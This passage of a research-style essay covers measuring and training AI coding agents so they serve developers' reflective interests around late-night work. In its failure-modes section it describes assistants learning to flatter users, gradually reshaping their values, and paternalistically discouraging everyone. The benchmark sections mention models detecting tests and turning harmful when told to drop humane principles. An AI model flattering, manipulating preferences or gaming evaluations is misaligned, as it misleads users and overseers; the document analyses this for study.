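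The simplest way to include the evening is to ask her about it a few days later. If $r_\text{now}$ is the immediate rating of a response and $r_\text{later}$ the delayed one, the model can learn from a weighted average,

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,r_\text{now} + \lambda\,r_\text{later}.$$

Suppose one response starts the fifth agent and suggests two more features. She rates it +3 at the time and −2 on reflection. Another response starts the agent, mentions her plan and offers to hold the results. She rates that one +1 at the time and +2 later. If the delayed rating has weight $\lambda$ and the immediate rating has the rest, the first response scores $3 - 5\lambda$ and the second $1 + \lambda$, so training favours the second when $\lambda$ is more than a third.

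Delayed ratings are rare and noisy, and one reply from the agent is only a small part of the evening being rated. Suppose a change in how the agent ends its tasks shifts next-day regret by a twentieth of a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, detecting this takes about $16/0.05^2 = 6{,}400$ ratings for each version, or 128,000 sessions if one user in twenty answers the follow-up question. A company whose agents have tens of millions of users could easily run that many sessions, but a university would find it hard. The users who answer may not be typical, though, and exhausted users may be the least likely to answer.

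Even with enough ratings, the model has to learn which of its replies mattered. Anderson and colleagues list several ways to do this at different costs. The cheapest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, and the most expensive is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out. Between these is a second model that predicts the outcome while the session is still going on. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be the predicted chance, after step $t$, that the developer will be glad of the session tomorrow. Each reply's reward then becomes

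$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

If the chance drops from 0.6 to 0.4 when the agent proposes another feature at 12:40, that reply loses 0.2 points immediately instead of the next morning. The predictions cancel out when the rewards are added up, as long as $\Phi$ is zero at the end, when the real rating is given. The method therefore speeds up learning without changing which behaviour scores best, though someone still has to decide what the real rating should measure.

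### Rewards from reflective dialogue

Another approach helps people work out what they want before the evening begins. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that learns one person's standards through conversation. The person first comments on a few very different examples of an agent's behaviour. A language model then guesses which features the person is judging by and suggests others to consider, and the person responds. Next, the person discusses the example that is hardest for the system to classify. Finally, a language model uses the entire conversation to judge new behaviour on the person's behalf.

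Thirty people took part in two studies of the system. In one, 21 people judged whether an agent that gathers apples in a small simulated orchard behaves respectfully towards its neighbours. In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. With the reflective conversation, the system predicted people's judgements of respect with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% when it saw only their comments on examples. These figures are adjusted so that guessing gives 50%. For the car, the figures were 65% and 53%.

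The gain is encouraging, but a system that wrongly predicts about a third of someone's judgements isn't ready to decide when to interrupt their work. Much simpler models did better on the car dilemmas, reaching 79% accuracy after seeing 30 labelled examples from each person. In the orchard, where people disagreed more about what counts as respect, the same kind of model reached only 59%. Reflection therefore seems most useful when people's standards differ and examples are scarce. People's standards for working late do differ, and few people would label 30 evenings. Blair and colleagues did not test the method on AI assistants. They used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and current models would probably do better.

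The developer might have this conversation on a Sunday afternoon. She reads descriptions of a few late nights: one with an outage, one spent on a side project and one before an early meeting. She says which she would endorse, and the system suggests that she minds losing sleep only before days with meetings. If she agrees, the agent has a standard in her own words to apply at one in the morning. The conversations in the studies averaged 16 to 18 minutes, short enough to repeat every few months.

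### How such training can fail

A model trained on users' later judgements can become paternalistic even if its instructions don't tell it to be. Suppose seven in ten developers regret working after 1 a.m. and the other three are glad they did. If the training data pool everyone's ratings and the model can't tell people apart, it does best by discouraging all ten, including the three who know what they are doing. Letting users decline the mode helps, but a coach that is on by default feels different from one they have to turn on, and Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels can still steer people.

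Flattery is harder to notice. The follow-up question might arrive the next morning with a summary of everything the developer achieved overnight, and a warm summary raises the rating even if the night was a waste. If the rating is the sum of how the night went and how the assistant makes her feel about it, then stopping at eleven scores 2 + 0 = 2. Working until three and waking up to enthusiastic praise might score −2 + 5 = 3. A model trained on this rating learns to keep her up and praise her afterwards.

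Over months, an assistant could also change what she values. She might later rate it highly because it helped her stop on time, or because it persuaded her that people who stop on time are not serious about their work. Persuasion can also work in the other direction. An assistant that warns her about regret can make her regret an evening she would otherwise have been happy with, and her rating then appears to confirm the warning.

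Blair and colleagues found a mild form of this influence. Several participants revised their idea of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered. This may be good reflection, since a thoughtful friend would also raise new considerations. But participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, so if the system had talked them into its own categories, their labels would have been easier to predict. Some of the nine-point gain could have come from this.

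Someone other than the assistant could ask the follow-up question, and the user could write down her standards before the period she is judging. Developers could also keep the assistant from seeing individual users' ratings, so that it can't learn what to say to each of them. These precautions would help, but none would stop an assistant that changes people's values slowly enough for the written standards to change with them.

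### When the employer buys the agent

In many offices, the agent works for the employer as well as the developer, because the employer chooses it, pays for it and wants the output. Both are then principals, meaning people on whose behalf an agent acts, and they can want different things. At 1 a.m. the developer may want to stop, while her company has instructed the agent to offer the next task from the backlog whenever one is finished.

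The AI companies' documents give employers considerable power. According to Newsroom America's description of OpenAI's rules, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. An employer that builds its own assistant is in the developer's position, so its instructions generally take priority over those of its staff. Askell and colleagues let businesses that deploy Claude restrict what it does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests, for example by manipulating them with false urgency. An employer could therefore switch off comments about late hours, but it could not have Claude tell an employee that a report due on Friday is due tonight.

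Backlog suggestions fall between these cases. They are honest, and an employer may reasonably want staff to know what comes next. They are helpful at three in the afternoon, but at one in the morning they work against a plan the employee has told the agent about, and she may never learn that her employer asked for them. A sensible minimum would be for the agent to tell her, if she asks, that the suggestions follow the company's instructions.

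If she is working late because of an unrealistic quota, a reminder to go to bed is close to an insult. The agent could help more by finding out which of the five tasks must be ready by morning, or by drafting a message to her manager about the deadline. As with the four-day week, a rule for the whole team would help still more, such as having everyone's agents stop sending messages at eight. Only the employer can set such a rule, and some employers have reason to, since overwork leads tired people to approve bad code and good people to quit.

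Workplace accounts also complicate training on later judgement. An employee who thinks her manager can read her answer will say she was glad to work late, and a model trained on thousands of such answers learns what employees want their managers to hear. The data are sensitive even if nobody trains on them, because an agent has to keep some record to detect that someone is exhausted, and a company that owns the account may be able to read that record before deciding whom to lay off. Akhtar found that 56 of his 134 systems came with no explanation of what happened to the feelings or reflections they collected. An agent that comments on people's sleep should either keep its notes where the employer can't see them or not keep notes at all.

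## How to measure whether an assistant serves its users' reflective interests

A company that gives its agent quiet hours, or trains it on next-day ratings, still has to find out whether its users are better off. Most of the figures it already collects can't show this. The developer who planned to stop at eleven but started a fifth agent at one in the morning used more tokens and had a longer session, and she will probably be back tomorrow, whether she ended up with a product she is proud of or just lost a night's sleep.

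### Why usage figures can't answer the question

Token counts rise when an agent does work its user wanted, but also when it keeps trying without making progress. At JetBrains, they rose much faster than commits. The number of sessions can fall because the agent got everything right the first time or because the user gave up. Retention, the share of users who come back after a week or a month, is high both for tools people value and for tools they can't stop using. Someone whose agent finishes a month of bookkeeping in one evening may be mistaken for a lost customer because they have no reason to return soon.

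A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating a single reply, not the whole evening they spent with the assistant. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) consider such ratings too superficial to ensure that AI benefits people.

The problem is easy to state with Bayes' rule. Suppose a change to an agent either helps users or merely absorbs their time, and some measure then rises. The odds that the change helped are

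$$\frac{P(\text{helps}\mid\text{rise})}{P(\text{absorbs}\mid\text{rise})} = \frac{P(\text{helps})}{P(\text{absorbs})}\times\frac{P(\text{rise}\mid\text{helps})}{P(\text{rise}\mid\text{absorbs})}.$$

If token use rises after 80% of helpful changes and 80% of absorbing ones, the ratio of these rates is 1, and the company learns nothing from a rise about whether a change helped, however many tokens it counts. If users' endorsement a week later rises after 70% of helpful changes and 20% of absorbing ones, the ratio is 3.5. A company that started with even odds and sees endorsement rise can then be 78% confident that the change helped.

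### Hours, sleep, regret and money

Time diaries show whether time saved on coding went into reviewing code or into dinner with friends. But because they miss short episodes, a company could make its results look better by replacing an hour of evening work with 30 two-minute checks. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking, for each part of the evening, whether an agent was running and whether the person had to monitor it.

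Total hours don't show whether people wanted to work them. Two people may each work 45 hours, though one wanted to work 45 and the other 38. If each states a target at the start of the week, researchers can measure the overrun, which is zero for the first and seven hours for the second. A company could shrink the measured overrun by suggesting a target of 50 hours when people sign up. Workers with an impossible quota may also state a target they don't like. Researchers should therefore ask for the target before people get the agent, and ask separately how long they would work if their pay and prospects didn't depend on it.

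Sleep and after-hours activity can reveal harm that doesn't show up in total working hours. Sleep is the better measure, since evening work may make up for time off during the day, as it did for some staff at Trip.com. After-hours figures are also easy to manipulate, because a product can hold notifications until six in the morning so that they count as part of the next working day. Researchers should count the user's own activity rather than the agents' submissions, and define after-hours by each person's schedule.

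Researchers can measure endorsement by asking people, a week after an evening of work, whether they would rather have stopped earlier, stopped later, or done the same again. Asking how they felt that night isn't enough, because a developer may hate a difficult evening and be glad of it later. Anderson and colleagues give the similar example of an athlete who is in great discomfort during training but proud of a personal record.

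But people also tend to justify what they have done. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences had been weak or uncertain. A developer who hesitated at eleven about whether to keep working, then worked until two, may therefore report less regret than she would have predicted. She will probably also regret the night less if a survey first asks what she achieved than if it first asks how she slept. A company could exploit this by sending the survey right after a successful release. An outside researcher who chooses the evenings at random and varies the order of the questions would get less biased results.

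Choosing to limit one's own use is a sign of inner conflict, as in the phone experiment, but the share of users who do so is hard to interpret on its own. It may rise because the limits have improved or because the agent has become harder to stop using. A company can also keep the share low by hiding the setting, or raise it by turning the setting on for everyone. A company learns more by offering the limits prominently and recording how many people keep them after a month and how often they override them.

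Finally, researchers can ask how much money someone would accept to go without the agent for a month. To encourage a truthful answer, they draw a price at random after the person has named theirs. If the drawn price is higher, the person receives that amount and gives up the agent; otherwise they keep the agent and receive nothing. Because the draw sets the payment, naming a false price can only lead to an exchange the person doesn't want or prevent one they do.

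The payment people demand to give up an agent can reflect fear of falling behind as well as enjoyment. Someone may demand $400 to give up an agent they dislike because their colleagues would keep theirs. Researchers should also ask what payment the person would want if the entire team gave up its agents. If the same person would *pay* $100 for that, the $400 mostly measures the pressure to keep up. Payments also don't distinguish enjoyment from self-control problems, because a person who can't leave the agent alone may demand a high price too.

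### Judging an evening from later preferences

Kanwal and Tran give a formal definition of reflective endorsement. They describe a person's preferences at time $t$ as a state, $\theta_t$, with several layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to someone's identity, and general values. A trajectory, $\tau$, is everything that happens up to a final time $T$, including what the assistant does and how the person's beliefs and preferences change. The assistant's behaviour is acceptable only if

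$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{refl}}$ is the person's dissatisfaction when they look back with the preferences they have at $T$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the tolerable amount. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would prefer a version of events that was readily available. The developer could easily have stopped at eleven and read the results in the morning. If she wishes on Sunday that she had, the evening counts against the assistant. A wish that the project had needed no code would not count, because that alternative was not readily available.

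The result depends on $T$. She may regret the night once her alarm goes off, approve of it when the product sells, and regret it again when she thinks about how little she saw of her friends that year. Kanwal and Tran choose a fixed end point for simplicity, and mention that one could ask for endorsement over a whole period instead.

A harder problem is that the assistant may have shaped the preferences at $T$. Suppose a developer wants to work 40 hours a week in January. Over ten months her agent praises every late night, and the hours she wants to work rise by one a month. In November she works the 50 hours a week she now wants and is satisfied, so by the definition above nothing has gone wrong.

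Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence. They compare expected preferences under the assistant's policy $\pi$, meaning its way of behaving, with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}.$$

The function $d$ measures how far apart the two sets of preferences are, $B$ limits the total influence over time, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits it at each step. If the developer would have kept wanting 40 hours without the assistant, the gap is one hour after the first month and ten after the tenth, and the monthly gaps add up to 55. With $\delta_{\max} = 5$, the assistant exceeds the per-step limit in the sixth month, although she never complains.

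Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit how fast preferences shift, but it limits how far they are from the baseline. It would allow a jump of five hours in the first month but not a slow drift to six. Limiting the monthly change in the gap would fix this. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that is equally likely to push someone's preferred week from 40 hours up to 50 or down to 30 has a gap of zero.

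A strict limit on influence would also count good influence as a violation, such as an agent helping a workaholic discover that they like being home for dinner. Kanwal and Tran accept that preferences naturally change, and that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline when their existing preferences come from something like addiction. They leave the baseline, the distance and the tolerances for others to choose, and their definition is useful mainly because designers who use it have to state those choices.

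Researchers can estimate the baseline by randomly choosing who gets the assistant. The people who don't get it show how preferences would have developed without it.

### A year-long trial by team

In companies where few people have agents, researchers could give them to randomly chosen teams now and to the other teams a year later. Where everyone already has them, taking them away would be hard, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI. Researchers could instead randomly assign a default setting that makes the agent hold its results overnight and stop suggesting new tasks after the user's stated finishing time, unless the user switches this off. They could learn how agents affect working hours from the first trial and whether design can change that effect from the second.

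Either trial should run for a year. The randomized chatbot trials described in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lasted three to twelve weeks and mostly concerned loneliness, attachment and dependence. Twelve weeks is too short for the novelty to wear off, for managers to set new targets, or for a pay review.

Researchers would measure working hours, output, pay and endorsement. Output should mean something a customer receives, such as a release or a settled insurance claim. Pay matters because someone may be happy to work three extra hours for a promotion but not for no reward. Researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, because testing four independent outcomes at the 5% level would give them a 19% chance of at least one false positive if there were no real effects.

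To detect a difference of $\delta$ hours a week when weekly hours have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For one hour a week and a standard deviation of 10, $n$ is about 1,570.

Much of the variation in hours comes from some people consistently working longer weeks than others. Researchers can adjust for this by also measuring hours before the trial. If hours before and during the trial have a correlation of $r$, the number of people needed is multiplied by $1-r^2$. At $r = 0.7$ this is 0.51, so each group needs about 800 people.

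Randomizing by team pushes the number up again. Ten colleagues share a manager and the same deadlines, so their hours rise and fall together, and they provide less information than ten strangers. For teams of $m$ people whose hours have a correlation of $\rho$ within the team, the number grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| Individuals, no earlier measurement | 1,570 |
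| Individuals, earlier hours correlated at 0.7 | 800 |
| Teams of ten, same earlier measurement, $\rho = 0.05$ | 1,160 |
| Teams of ten, same earlier measurement, $\rho = 0.10$ | 1,520 |
| Third design, but half the people switch the default off | 4,640 |

The last row assumes that the default saves an hour only for people who keep it. The average effect is then half an hour, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

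Assigning whole teams is still worth the extra resources, because agents affect colleagues who don't use them. Suppose an agent adds two hours to its user's working week and one hour to that of a colleague who reviews the code. If the colleague is in the control group, the trial finds an effect of one hour instead of two. Assigning whole teams keeps most of these effects inside one group. It can't measure the effect of competition between companies, since a few hundred teams with agents won't change what customers expect from an entire industry.

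People who leave could also distort the results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that long studies lose participants, and in this one exhausted participants may leave first. If people who work 60 hours quit, average hours fall and average satisfaction rises among those who remain. Researchers should count resignations as an outcome and try to interview the people who leave.

The control group can also help show whether the agent has shaped its users' preferences. Its members could read anonymous descriptions of agent users' evenings and say which they would endorse. If agent users approve of evenings that similar people without agents would regret, the agent may have changed what its users want. But the users may instead have learned something about the work that the control group doesn't know, so the disagreement would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove manipulation.

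### Scripted evenings with an agent

A trial takes a year, and by then the company may have replaced the model twice. Developers can test a new model's behaviour in a few hours with a simulated user. In one script, the user says at 9 a.m. that she wants to stop at 11 p.m., works through forty requests with a visible clock, and asks for another agent at 1 a.m. In other versions, she has set a strict limit, a customer's website is down, or she explains that she slept all afternoon.

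Developers could score whether an agent respects a user's stopping time, makes needless follow-up offers, or lectures her when she doesn't want it. Suppose she plans to stop work at eleven. If this is only a plan, the agent should mention it once, but if she asked for a strict limit, it should queue the task. After eleven, an unrequested offer to build a settings page would count as needless, but a warning that the new code deletes customer data would not. Unwanted lecturing would include repeating a reminder she has dismissed or telling her to rest at 8:30 in the morning.

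The test needs scripts in which the user has no reason to stop, because without them a model that always tells users to stop would get a perfect score. A simple score is the percentage of scripts calling for a reminder in which the model gives one, minus the percentage of other scripts in which it gives one. A model that never gives reminders scores 0 (0 − 0), as does one that always gives them (100 − 100). A model that gives them in 90% of the right cases and 5% of the wrong ones scores 85.

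Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, use methods that would suit such tests. Their simulated user pursues fixed aims at certain points in the conversation and improvises in between. Repeated conversations differed in whether they covered the planned aims 6% of the time with these fixed points and 19% of the time without them. A second model judges the conversation without seeing the simulated user's instructions. It also has rules for contradictory behaviour, which would matter if an agent reminded the user of her bedtime and then proposed three new features.

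Models increasingly detect these tests and may behave better during them than in ordinary use. Developers also have to test the finished product, because a model that never suggests more work can still run inside an app that sends a notification every four minutes.

### What existing benchmarks score

In HumanAgencyBench, Sturgeon and colleagues used 3,000 simulated requests to score 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. A judge model starts each reply at ten points and deducts for faults. Average scores in 2025 ranged from 24% for clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation.

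The benchmark's tests of value manipulation come closest to the question of working hours. In each test, a user who cares a lot about something odd, such as palindromes, must choose between that and a conventional benefit such as money. The model does well if it helps the user follow their own value. A developer who would rather be home by six than finish another feature needs the same kind of help, but none of the tests cover her situation. The model also gives only one reply per test, so the benchmark can't detect an agent that gradually persuades her to keep working over the course of an evening.

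HumaneBench tests models against eight principles, including respect for users' attention and long-term wellbeing. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes how the organization Building Humane Technology ran 15 models through 800 scenarios, first normally and then with instructions to follow or to disregard the principles. All 15 behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. According to the news site ForkLog, 67% became harmful when told to disregard the principles. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept following them. The test with instructions to disregard the principles is the most relevant to offices, where an employer can write an agent's instructions.

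In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues published tests of ten newer models, with 809 criteria adapted from 26 sources. Each conversation lasts up to six turns, and the simulated user tries to make the model fail.

| Source of the criteria | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| HumanAgencyBench | 72.7% | 45.8% |
| HumaneBench | 64.4% | 34.0% |
| Emotional Dependence | 62.8% | 35.0% |
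| All 26 sources | 68.7% | 53.1% |

The scores aren't comparable with the original ones because the conversations and the scoring differ. Models avoided inviting the user to come back or keep talking in only one of the 60 conversations that tested for this (1.7%), which covered ten models and six scenarios. This fits the worry about needless follow-up offers, but the users were looking for emotional support, and a harmless "let me know if you need anything else" might count as a failure.

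A very low score can also mean that the test is bad. On seven criteria about intruding on people's planning, all ten models failed every conversation, and the researchers want to check the scoring before they attribute the failures to the models. Experts also disagree about what counts as good behaviour. When several of them judged the same conversations on four HumaneBench criteria, pairs gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion.

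None of these benchmarks measures working time. ImpactBench divides its criteria into 14 areas, including career and finance, but none is devoted to working hours or rest. A model could do well on all of them and still keep its user working late into the night by suggesting one good idea after another. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* warns that the scores measure behaviour in stress tests, not how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary use or what happens to people afterwards.

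A trial could test whether scores in the scripted evenings predict when real users stop working. Researchers would randomly give teams one of two versions of an agent, one of which scores much higher in the scripts. If users of that version don't stop closer to their own targets than the other users do, the scripts measure the wrong thing. The trial would also guard against developers training a model to pass the test. That risk is one reason Sturgeon and colleagues don't want anyone to treat their scores as a target. Developers would have to repeat the scripts for every new model, because scores can differ widely between models. On keeping social boundaries, the Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%.

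### Measuring evenings without watching them

Most of the better measures require information that people have good reason to keep from their employer. A record of when someone sleeps, works and regrets working could reveal an illness, a new baby or a search for another job. A manager could also use it to find out who is willing to work at midnight, which would give people another reason to work late.

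Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may also behave differently when they know someone is recording them. In a trial, both groups know this, so some of the effect cancels out. But asking people every week whether they regret their late nights may itself lead them to stop working earlier. Researchers could give some teams questionnaires only at the start and the end, to measure the effect of the weekly ones.

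The safest arrangement is for a university or another outside body to collect the data on people's own devices and give the employer only group results. Even an average can reveal one person's hours. If ten people average 3 hours of evening work a week, and the average falls to 2.5 after one of them leaves, anyone can work out that this person did 7.5 hours, provided the others' hours didn't change. Reporting only on large groups, and only once or twice a year, makes this harder.

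For sensitive questions, researchers can let chance protect each answer. Everyone secretly flips a coin before answering whether they wish they had worked less last month. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say yes. No manager can conclude anything certain from a yes. If $y$ is the share who say yes, the true share is

$$p = 2y - 1.$$

If 65% say yes, about 30% actually wish they had worked less. This protection makes the estimate less precise, so at that level researchers need over four times as many people to match the reliability of direct answers.

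Software can also guess people's state of mind from what they write, so they wouldn't have to fill out questionnaires. For example, an agent might infer that its user is exhausted from the spelling in prompts written at 1 a.m. Mitchell and colleagues want better tools of this kind but consider current ones weak approximations that work only in particular contexts. In an office, such tools would also be more intrusive than a survey, because employees can skip a question about sleep but can't do their jobs without writing prompts.

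Consent is harder to get at work than in an ordinary experiment, because employees may worry about how refusing will look. The employer therefore shouldn't know who takes part. The outside body could invite and pay staff directly, and people who decline could use the same agent, with the same settings, as the rest of their team.
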